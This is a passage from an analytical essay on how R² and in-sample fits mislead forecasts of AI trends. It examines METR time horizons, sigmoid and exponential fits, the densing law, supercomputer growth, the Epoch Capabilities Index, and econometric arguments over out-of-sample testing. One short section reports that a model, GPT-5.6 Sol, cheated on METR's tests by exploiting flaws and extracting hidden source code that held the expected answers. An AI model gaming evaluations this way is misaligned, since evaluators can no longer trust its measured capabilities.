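Ge and colleagues' own results show how much the fitting target matters. They also tried a larger model that multiplies two components, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason step by step. They fitted it to the results of individual tasks instead of to the horizons in minutes, so there was no reason to expect a low error on raw minutes. That error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential, even though the larger model with exponential components includes the simple exponential as a limiting case and so should be able to fit at least as well.

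With sigmoid components, the larger model's error was 204, lower than METR's 340. But Ge and colleagues say the comparison "is not rigorous" because their model has more parameters.

In an online dispute in 2025, one analyst had already drawn the opposite conclusion from METR's data. He argued that a hyperbola, which reaches an infinite horizon in the near future, fitted better than an exponential. He got this result because he fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the raw scale. The hyperbola's total squared error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29.

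A second analyst refitted the exponential to the raw horizons, and its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When he fitted both curves to the logarithms, the hyperbola fitted much worse than the exponential. The first analyst accepted the correction. The same mistake had favoured a curve that grows explosively in one case and a curve that levels off in the other, because each had been fitted on the scale used for scoring.

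The second analyst found that a double exponential, which implied much faster growth, was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye, and that a sigmoid, which implied much slower growth, had a lower error. He didn't conclude that the exponential would keep forecasting well.

### Four curves on equal terms

Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, made a fairer comparison by using a single statistical model for the task results and changing only the assumed path of AI ability over time. He tried a straight path, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, as well as a quadratic path, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling.

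All four described the data about equally well, including on a leave-one-out score, which estimates how well a model predicts results that it hasn't seen. Those results come from the same period as the rest, however, so the score doesn't test forecasts. The forecasts were far apart:

| Path of ability | One-month horizon (average date) | 125-year horizon (average date) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
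| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a path that becomes infinite on a fixed date. His estimate of that date stayed close to the range he had assumed at the start, which means the data contained almost no information about the date.

Moss's main analysis used METR's newer data, which don't go back to GPT-2. A commenter objected that some of the curves would fit the full record worse. When Moss added the older models, the scores still differed very little, although the early models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Someone who prefers one of these curves therefore needs a reason other than its fit, such as a view about computing power or automated research.

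### How the forecasts turned out

The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues implies that METR's frontier horizon will level off at about 200 minutes. A symmetric sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which their fit places on 6 June 2025. The frontier horizon on that date was about 100 minutes, interpolating between o3's 92 and Grok 4's 110.

METR had already published a higher value. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, it added Claude Opus 4.5 to its web page with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks and 320 minutes on the enlarged collection. The 95% interval on the old tasks ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this measurement alone couldn't rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

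Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, 295 days after o3, was a harder test. METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. The table compares this with the sigmoid's ceiling and with exponentials that start from o3's 121 minutes on the enlarged collection.

| Forecast for early February 2026 | Minutes | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
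| Sigmoid at its ceiling | 200 | 3.6 |
| Doubling every 207 days (METR's full record) | 325 | 2.2 |
| Doubling every 166 days (fast end of METR's interval) | 415 | 1.7 |
| Doubling every 143 days (2024 models only) | 505 | 1.4 |

Both the sigmoid and METR's main trend, an exponential, predicted too low a time horizon for Opus 4.6. The sigmoid did worse, and its ceiling is too low by a factor of 2.7 even after it is raised by a factor of 1.3 to allow for the new tasks. Measurement error might account for the exponential's miss, because its prediction of 325 minutes is just inside METR's interval, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. The sigmoid's ceiling is below that interval with or without the adjustment.

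The best forecast in the table came from the trend with the least data. Kwa and colleagues reasonably had low confidence in growth rates estimated from 2024 and 2025 alone, because they had only seven frontier models from those years. Those models cover less than a year and only about 1.1 orders of magnitude of growth. If the points scattered around both trends by the same factor of 1.5, the corrected range formula would give an R² of about 0.8 for the seven models and more than 0.97 for the full six-year record, even though the six-year trend gave the worse forecast.

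The larger model of Ge and colleagues needs a separate test because its projections resemble METR's exponential until about July 2026. Its reasoning component reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026 and can at most double after that. An exponential that starts from o3's 121 minutes and doubles every 207 days reaches about eight hours by that date. This model's horizon should therefore level off at roughly 16 hours, or somewhat higher if basic ability still had room to grow.

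*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, replaces the question in the original title with a denial. The abstract still says that the sigmoid's inflection point has passed and that the aim is to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast. The poor forecasts from both kinds of curve are better evidence for that fragility than for the claim in the new title.

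### Scott Alexander and Lindy's Law

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, responds to the sigmoid forecast. He accepts that all exponential growth ends eventually, but objects that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they make their forecast. His two other examples are United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to flatten out and repeated energy forecasts that solar installations would stop accelerating.

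He says a forecaster would ideally understand the process behind the trend. Failing that, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which gives it roughly seven more years. Under the usual version of the rule, a process of age a has a b ÷ (a + b) chance of ending within the next b years. The AI trend is about seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

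This argument doesn't use R², which is an advantage, because a trend's age at least bears on how long it might last. But the result depends on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander's argument is about the time until a trend changes shape. If the speed-up in 2024 counts as a change of shape, the present trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and it has a 50% chance of ending within another two years.

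Lindy's Law can also fail badly in a single case. In 2004, processor clock speeds had been rising for 33 years, so the rule would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at about 6%. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but it shows that the rule can't replace knowledge of what limits a trend, such as heat or budgets. The rule also doesn't give a growth rate. Someone who correctly expected exponential growth to continue after o3 could still have used a doubling time of 207 days and underestimated Opus 4.6 by a factor of two.

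### The last points are the least certain

The most recent measurements have the greatest influence on whether a trend appears to be bending, and in METR's series they are also the least reliable. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the success curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on early ones. Other reasonable choices of curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%.

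The estimates have become sensitive to the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most of the difference comes from a handful of research problems on which the model did very well.

If METR counts all the model's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon drops from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record is better. The few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and the shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length.

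Such changes would barely affect R². The series spans about 4.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, and the fall from 12 hours to 7 moves one of about 16 points by only 0.22 orders of magnitude. This changes R² by less than 0.01, but it lengthens the doubling time since o3 from 115 days to 161. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

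The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR's March note finds that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, as the highest values in noisy data tend to be. The note suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% reduction would leave Opus 4.6 with a horizon of nearly five hours, above the sigmoid's ceiling.

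By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged collection were that long.

In the next measurement, in June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated those attempts, and considered neither figure reliable. A trend line fitted with either value could still have a high R².

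METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the update includes longer tasks and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

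The 207-day exponential from o3 gives about 11 hours for Astra's release in September, which is too low by a factor of 3.7 if a working week is 40 hours. On the same assumption, the sigmoid's ceiling is too low by a factor of 12, and the larger model's rough 16-hour limit by a factor of 2.5. These factors are approximate because the tasks changed.

The faster growth is now a common finding, although estimates of the rate vary. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards, roughly a tenfold rise each year. A chart by Dror Poleg, with data up to April 2026, gives METR's fitted doubling times as 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole record. The whole-record figure has fallen only from 207 to 188 days, so a forecaster who relies on it will keep underestimating time horizons for as long as the faster growth lasts.

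### What a straight line in horizons means

The comparison so far has assumed that the horizon is a reasonable measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examine that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They point out that a horizon, unlike the number of transistors on a chip, is an estimate from a fitted model. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it.

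Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes over most of the range, but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that could manage 3-minute tasks therefore needed only a small improvement to manage 30-minute ones, but a much larger improvement to go from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase.

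Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

Equal steps on the log axis therefore don't always represent equal gains in ability. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes in March 2023, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes, so much of the frontier's rise in those years was in the flat region. A high R² can't show this, because it measures only how closely the log horizons follow a straight line over time.

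Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential pattern. They note that METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it doesn't build the growth in. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may be a better record of general ability on its tasks than of time horizons in the strict sense.

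That distinction will matter as METR adds longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising with task length in the same way beyond a day of human work. If it flattens again over some range of lengths, measured horizons could jump without any unusual advance in AI. If it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving at the same pace, and someone fitting a sigmoid would find a ceiling caused by the tasks.

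## Fit statistics in other claims about AI trends

Other researchers also extrapolate from METR's measurements. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi et al., 2026) argues that an economy built around endless growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. It begins with evidence that AI is growing exponentially, including a chart that extends METR's time horizons to the end of 2030. The paper projects that AI will by then be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, measuring capability by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

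### Ten models out of 32

The chart shows 32 models, but O'Neill and colleagues fitted the line to only the ten with "gpt" in their names. This excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were frontier models, and includes gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model that OpenAI released two days before GPT-5. Five of the ten are versions of GPT-4 released over 14 months, so the slope depends heavily on GPT-2 at one end and three models from 2025 at the other.

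The line appears to have been too low already in 2025, based on the projection's own numbers. With a doubling time of about 7 months, it rises roughly 600-fold between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the end of 2030. The forecast is only 200 times GPT-5's level, so GPT-5 must have been at about three times the line's value. With a doubling time of 7.5 months, GPT-5 would still have been at twice the line's value.

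O'Neill and colleagues report an R² of 0.88 for all 32 models, well below the value of at least 0.96 that METR reports for frontier models alone. Weaker models add scatter below the frontier, and METR excludes most of them. Both fits have a doubling time of 6.8 months, so they forecast the same growth rate despite their different R² values. Horizons have since grown faster than either fit implies.

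### R² as an entry requirement

The same paper has a chart comparing the doubling times of 12 AI trends, from computing power to patents. O'Neill and colleagues started with 298 series and kept the 158 that had an R² of at least 0.50, a positive doubling time, and a confidence interval that was also positive and narrower than twice the doubling time. They then picked 12 of these as a representative set.

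These filters are a reasonable way to find series with a meaningful doubling time. But by the range formula, an R² of 0.50 requires a rise of about 3.5 times the residual standard deviation. A series with a residual factor of 1.5 must grow at least fourfold to be included, and a shrinking series is always excluded. Because the filters removed most of the counterexamples, the chart can't show how common exponential growth is among measures of AI.

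Five of the 12 trends show how little R² reveals about the precision of a growth rate:

| Series | Points | R² | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model scoring over 60% on MMLU, a knowledge test (halving time) | 5 | 0.96 | 3.3 (2.5–5.1) |
| Training compute of frontier models | 47 | 0.98 | 5.3 (5.1–5.5) |
| Parameter count of frontier models | 40 | 0.66 | 8.9 (7.2–11.6) |
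| Private investment in AI robotics | 7 | 0.80 | 9.5 (6.1–21.9) |
| Installed NVIDIA computing power | 24 | 1.00 | 9.8 (9.5–10.1) |

The parameter counts have the lowest R² in the table, yet their growth rate is known more precisely than that of the smallest-model series, which has an R² of 0.96. That series has only five points, so the smallest model that passes the test might be shrinking fivefold or 28-fold a year.

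The R-squared for the NVIDIA series rounds to 1, partly because the series is a running total, which smooths out erratic sales. Its interval is also too narrow, because ordinary regression treats the 24 totals as independent.

### The densing law

A better-known trend also concerns how small a model can be for a given level of performance. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model's capability density as its effective number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) divided by its actual number. The effective number is how many parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

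Xiao and colleagues measured 29 open base models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of maximum density over time and got an R² of about 0.93, with density doubling every 3.3 months. They call this a law and deduce several corollaries, including that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls exponentially. They expect a model half the size to match today's best in about three months.

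The models date from 2023 onwards and the paper from December 2024, so the trend spans at most about two orders of magnitude. An R² of 0.93 then implies a residual factor of up to about 1.5, which is a fairly close fit. But the line follows a maximum, which can only rise, and it covers less than two years. Xiao and colleagues also report that density growth sped up by 50% after the release of ChatGPT, so the growth rate might change again.

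R² also doesn't reflect errors in the conversion from benchmark scores to effective size. Xiao and colleagues trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and extrapolated from their performance to evaluate models with billions. In the conversion formula, the logarithm of effective size is proportional to 1/α, where α describes how quickly the reference models improve with size. If the estimate of α were half the true value and the other terms were unchanged, every difference in log effective size would double. The estimated doubling time would then be half what it should be, assuming actual sizes showed no trend. R² would stay almost the same, because rescaling the vertical axis doesn't affect it. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models.

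*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a later test, gave a mixed result. It measures how well 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recall facts. Across these models, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 15 percentage points of accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months, a year of progress would add about as much accuracy as a tenfold increase in size. Accuracy at a fixed size should therefore have risen by about 15 points a year, but it stayed flat.

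The same paper accepts that density rose on reasoning benchmarks between 2024 and 2026. It attributes this to developers finding more efficient ways to use parameters for procedures and language, but not for storing facts. The densing law may therefore describe progress in reasoning well but factual recall poorly. Its R² of 0.93 came from averaging over five benchmarks and did not reveal that difference.

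### The growth of AI supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) fitted log-linear trends to 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), and the number of chips grew 1.6-fold (1.5 to 1.8).

A reader can calculate an approximate R² from these intervals using R² = t² ÷ (t² + n − 2), where t is the slope divided by its standard error and n is the number of systems. With 57 systems, R² is about 0.88 for performance and 0.52 for the number of chips. Over five years, uncertainty in the slope changes the forecast by a factor of about 1.5 either way for performance and 1.7 for chips. These factors are much closer together than the R² values, which differ mainly because performance rose by 2.5 orders of magnitude and chip counts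 by only 1.3.

Pilz and colleagues projected from the leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, using the growth rate of the top-ten systems, and got 2 × 10²² operations a second in June 2030. But the leading system had grown more slowly than the top ten as a group. Colossus was about 57 times as powerful as Summit, the leader in January 2019, so the leading system's power grew only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 6 × 10²¹ operations a second in 2030, less than a third of the published figure. The 90% interval for the growth rate doesn't include 1.9, because it reflects scatter around the top-ten trend and not uncertainty about which trend to use.

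The higher rate has been more accurate so far. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus began operating in August 2024, whereas Pilz and colleagues assumed nine months. If the record had doubled every seven months from March 2025, it would have reached about 8.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second by June 2026, about 1.7 times their rounded forecast of 5 × 10²⁰. This comparison is rough because the two sources may measure capacity differently.

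Pilz and colleagues had data on only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and none of Apple's. If the missing systems differ from the others, the estimated trend could be wrong even if it fits the data closely.

Besides the fit, they support the forecast by examining whether the world could supply the 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power that the leading system of 2030 would need. They consider the chips and the money plausible. They expect power to be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is as much as nine nuclear reactors generate, and the need for it may push companies to spread training across several sites. Single systems could then grow more slowly than the trend while total computing power kept growing.

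### A break in April 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on this scale. Scores rise roughly linearly with time, so Epoch doesn't take logarithms, and "decades spanned" doesn't apply. R² still depends on range in the same way.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after.

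Epoch's published scores show why a break might be preferable to a single line. Between December 2021 and November 2025, 17 of the scored models set a new record on release. A single line through their scores has a slope of 10.9 points a year and an R² of 0.94. If the slope can change in April 2024, it is 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after, close to Epoch's rates, and R² rises to 0.97.

R² had to rise, since the piecewise fit has two more parameters, the change in slope and its date. By the Bayesian information criterion, a break in a series of 17 points is worth including only if it reduces the residual variation by at least 28%, and this one reduces it by 42%. Epoch AI also uses this criterion in later work to choose between a single line and a break.

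The evidence about the earlier period is weaker. The best score climbed from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, about 13 points a year. It then rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months to April 2024. The rate of 8 points a year is therefore an average of fast growth and almost no growth. Progress since the break is only slightly faster than it was before GPT-4. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and even GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also describes a single break as a simple scenario and says that real accelerations might be more gradual.

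To test the later rate, the table extends both fits, which use only the 17 earlier records, and compares them with the scores Epoch AI has published for the record-setting models of 2026.

| Record-setting model | Score | Single line | Line with a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 |
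| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 |

The line with a break was never off by more than 1.5 points, while the single line was 3 to 6 points too low. Their R² values differed by only 0.03, but by June their forecasts were six points apart, about five months of progress at the faster rate. Epoch revises old scores between editions, usually by a point or less, so the comparison isn't exact.

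So the later data support Epoch's figure of 15 points a year, at least for lead times of about seven months. Epoch's own updated estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. By early August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, and the line with a break was nearly 3 points too high. But records come in jumps, and a two-month gap isn't unusual. The test provides little evidence about whether the acceleration began in April or September 2024, or whether it was sudden.

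### Scoring forecasts instead of fits

Researchers who study neural scaling laws have had a similar debate. These laws relate a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, to its size or the amount of training data. They are usually power laws, which are straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers fit them to small models to predict how a large, expensive one will perform, so an error in extrapolation can waste a lot of money.

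Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by extrapolation loss instead of reporting the best-fitting parameters. Extrapolation loss is the error at scales beyond those used for the fit. It is similar to the forecast error in a hindcast, but with model size or amount of data in place of time. They proposed a method of estimating the parameters, found that it extrapolated more accurately than earlier methods in several fields, and released 90 tasks so that others could run the same comparison.

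Suppose, as an invented example, that no model can get a loss below 1, and that the part of the loss above 1 halves with each tenfold increase in size. Four models with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters have losses of 5, 3, 2 and 1.5. A straight line fitted to these four points on logarithmic axes has an R² of 0.98, but for a model with 1 trillion parameters it predicts an impossible loss of 0.42, when the true value is 1.06.

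The line has no term for the floor, so the flattening of the loss near the floor lowers the fitted exponent, which measures the rate of improvement. The fit gives 0.17, while the true exponent is 0.30. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out this irreducible loss can easily make an exponent too small by more than a factor of two.

Researchers still commonly compare functional forms by fit, and that paper does too. For loss against the amount of data, its best power laws have mean squared errors 50 to 100 times lower than those of its best exponentials. A gap that large is good evidence about form within the range tested, and is far larger than the few hundredths of R² that separate most trend lines. But power laws fitted about as well when models learned to predict random walks on graphs as when they learned natural language, so a good power-law fit doesn't identify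 anything specific to language.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applied held-out testing to forecasts of AI agents' capabilities, hindcasting six methods on 38 language models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it into a score. The team chose a two-step method that uses release date to predict a chess-style rating based on human judgements, then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score.

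Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by the beginning of 2026, agents with basic tools and prompting would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and state-of-the-art agents would solve 87%. These figures differ by 33 points, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which kind of agent counts. The hindcasts covered a leaderboard of language models, not agents, so the method's past accuracy may not carry over to these forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

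Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of ability. For each measure, the team fitted every curve to the data before a series of cut-off dates and scored its predictions for the six months after each date. On three of the measures, including the Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

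The team had some benefit of hindsight. The first test on the Capabilities Index uses data only up to June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out, when a forecaster would have had no reason to fit a separate line to them. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch concludes that progress sped up but that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

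A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

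## What a good in-sample fit is worth, and what to report with it

Epoch's WeirdML data, like the data on many technology trends, cover too short a period for a hindcast to prove much. There is a serious case for relying on in-sample evidence instead. Holding back four of twelve points to test a line wastes information that could have made the line more accurate. A straight line has only two parameters, so it has little room to fit noise, and its R² could have been low but wasn't. Econometricians have also shown that formal tests on held-back data can be weaker than tests on the full sample, and that holding back data doesn't protect against researchers who try many models and publish the best one. On this view, an analyst with twelve good points should fit all of them and trust the line.

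Each of these premises is at least partly true, but together they support a description of the past much better than they support a forecast.

### How much a straight line can overfit

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, calculate how far a regression's in-sample errors understate its errors on new data. If the scatter is independent, with variance s², and the model has the right form, each fitted parameter lowers the expected sum of squared errors by s² in the sample and raises it by s² on new data. For a line fitted to twelve points, the expected sums are 10s² and 14s², so the typical error is √1.4, or about 1.18, times as large on new data. In a log-linear fit, a typical error of a factor of 1.6 in the sample becomes a factor of about 1.7 on new data.

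So the parsimony argument, which Kwa and colleagues also use for METR's trend, is correct about noise, because a straight line fitted to a dozen points won't overfit it badly.

The calculation assumes, however, that the new data come from the same process and the same values of the predictor. For a time trend, that would mean measuring the same years again. If the analyst extends the line by the length of the record, the standard regression formula gives a typical miss of a factor of about 2.4, even if the trend holds and the scatter is independent. The clock-speed line also had twelve points and a residual factor of 1.6, and its forecast for 2024 was too high by a factor of 43. Having only two parameters didn't help, because the trend changed and a straight line has only one slope.

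Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, repeat a warning that Campbell and Robert Shiller gave about the 1990s, when share prices were extremely high relative to dividends and earnings. They wrote that "we cannot trust a linear regression line" once a predictor has moved so far from its historical range. Trend forecasts have a similar problem because the predictor is the date, which is always outside its historical range.

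### What a low score rules out

R² is most informative when it is low and the series covers a wide range. By the range formula, an R² of 0.5 over four orders of magnitude means the line typically misses by a factor of 14, which is good evidence that it describes the data badly.

A high R² is also evidence against some other growth patterns. If a quantity grows by the same amount every year from 1 to 1,000, a log-linear fit to closely spaced measurements has an R² of only 0.77, so an R² of 0.96 is strong evidence against linear growth. It isn't evidence against the logistic, the plateau or the change of growth rate described earlier, because log-linear fits to those all have an R² at least that high.

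A close fit is also useful for questions about the period it covers, which do not depend on the trend continuing. An analyst can estimate the value for a missing year with a typical error of about the residual factor, or summarise several decades of growth with one average rate.

### The cost of holding data back

Suppose an analyst fits a line to the first eight of twelve evenly spaced points and tests it on the last four. If the scatter is independent, the standard error of the slope is about 85% larger than it would be with all twelve.

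The test is also weak. If shocks accumulate, four forecast errors from one cut-off provide little more information than one. The errors after three and four intervals, for example, are nearly the same because they share three shocks and the same mistake in the growth rate. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, the correlation between these two errors is about 0.9.

Even a good predictor can fail such a test. Campbell and Thompson show in an earlier version of their paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, that a variable with a real and stable relationship to stock returns is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period. A single hindcast, good or bad, therefore isn't enough to accept or reject a method.

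These are good reasons not to rely on one short hindcast, but they don't make R² a better guide to forecast error. The hindcast takes some extra work, but the analyst can still use all twelve points for the final forecast. Researchers can also make up for weak individual tests by pooling many series, as Farmer and Lafond did because most of their technologies had too few years of data to test alone.

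Diebold (2017) describes research in which bagging (averaging results over many resampled versions of the data) greatly reduced the inefficiency of choosing a model by its out-of-sample performance. But resampling data from a period of steady growth can't show what happens when growth stops.

### Tests with more power

Inoue and Kilian (2002) make the most technical part of the defence in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, a working paper later published in *Econometric Reviews*. They consider questions such as whether the ratio of dividends to share prices helps predict stock returns. An in-sample test fits a regression to all the data and checks whether the coefficient on the ratio differs from zero. An out-of-sample test fits the regression to earlier data, forecasts later returns, and checks whether its errors are smaller than those of a model without the ratio.

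Relationships that are significant in sample often disappear out of sample, and many researchers conclude that they were never real. Inoue and Kilian argue that the out-of-sample test may have missed a real relationship, because such tests have less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a relationship that exists. In their simulations, which used between 30% and 70% of the data for the first fit, in-sample tests had more power in every case where the researcher had considered only one predictor.

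They also argue that in-sample tests don't produce more false positives if researchers use the right thresholds for significance. Adding useless predictors raises R², but it also raises the R² needed to pass an F test.

Holding data back also does not prevent data mining, which here means trying many predictors and reporting only the best. A researcher can run a hindcast, see the result, change the model and run it again. When Inoue and Kilian corrected the significance thresholds for a search over two predictors, the in-sample test of a coefficient with a known sign still had more power than every out-of-sample test. When the sign was not known, some out-of-sample tests that refitted the model after each new observation sometimes did better than the in-sample test.

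These results assume large samples, linear models where the smaller is a special case of the larger, and stationary predictors, whose averages and spreads don't change over time. The date isn't stationary. Inoue and Kilian also distinguish testing whether a relationship exists from choosing a forecasting model, where a misspecified model may be the better choice. They leave open how the tests compare when the models are misspecified or evolve gradually. Farmer and Lafond expect models of something as complicated as technological progress to be misspecified, so they consider out-of-sample testing particularly important.

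The power results also concern formal tests, and R² by itself has no null hypothesis or critical value. The F test usually reported with a log-linear fit can only reject a flat line.

Inoue and Kilian write, in discussing structural breaks, that with enough data the usual F test will detect a relationship that existed during only part of the record, while an out-of-sample test may miss it. They reasonably count this in favour of the F test, since the relationship did exist, but a forecaster needs to know whether it still exists. In the earlier plateau example, the slope would be highly significant even though growth had stopped, while a hindcast from the date when growth stopped would show the problem.

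### Comparing models and comparing forecasts

The econometrician Francis Diebold has also criticised how people use held-back data. He and Roberto Mariano developed a standard test for comparing forecasts in 1995. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold writes that the test was never intended for comparing models, and that he considers full-sample procedures simpler and more compelling for that purpose.

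Hansen and Timmermann's *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* provided some of the support for his view. It shows that, in large samples, a common out-of-sample test is equivalent to one based on Wald statistics, which measure how far estimated coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty. Diebold (2013) concluded in a blog post that, at least in the settings Hansen and Timmermann studied, comparing models out of sample reduces statistical power and "delivers no extra benefit".

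His argument is strongest when the aim is to find which model best describes a process that stays the same throughout the sample. But a claim that a trend will continue is a forecast, and Diebold still considers his test useful for comparing forecasts. A full-sample comparison can also miss a bend even when it uses every point efficiently, as AIC and BIC usually did with the logistic at half its ceiling.

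Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment*, a reply to Diebold's 2015 article, defends out-of-sample tests as a partial safeguard against data mining. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and fitted every model that used a given number of predictors from a pool. They then recorded how often the best model appeared to beat the true model, which has no predictors, by a margin that a single model reaches by chance 5% of the time in the sample. With a pool of 25 predictors, the best model exceeded this margin in the sample more than 70% of the time. On new data, a researcher using four predictors at a time would have to try 4,845 models to have even a 5% chance of exceeding it.

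The safeguard is only partial because an analyst can also choose the cut-off date after seeing the results. Hansen and Timmermann report that searching over cut-off dates can raise a 5% false-positive rate above 20%. The clock-speed hindcasts from 1993 and 2004 erred in opposite directions, so an analyst could pick the one that supported a preferred conclusion.

Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. A good out-of-sample result is more likely to be a fluke if the same model fits badly in-sample, so in-sample fit is still a useful check on a hindcast.

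### Out-of-sample R² and its benchmark

Campbell and Thompson score forecasts with the out-of-sample R² that Hawinkel and colleagues describe, which can be written for any benchmark:

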